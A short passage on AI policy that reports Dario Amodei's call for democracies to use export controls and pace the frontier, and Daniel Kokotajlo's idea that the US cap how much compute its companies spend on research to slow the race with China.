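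Some people in the AI industry want governments to go further, but they differ on which countries should cooperate. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei described cooperation in June 2026 mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to wall itself off from autocracies. If those democracies alone followed his September call to pace the frontier, China would be more likely to overtake them unless the export controls slowed it too.

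Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before it seeks a deal with China. One tentative idea is to require them to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese developers copy much of what American companies do. If he is right, the United States could take this first step with little risk, even if China did not immediately follow.
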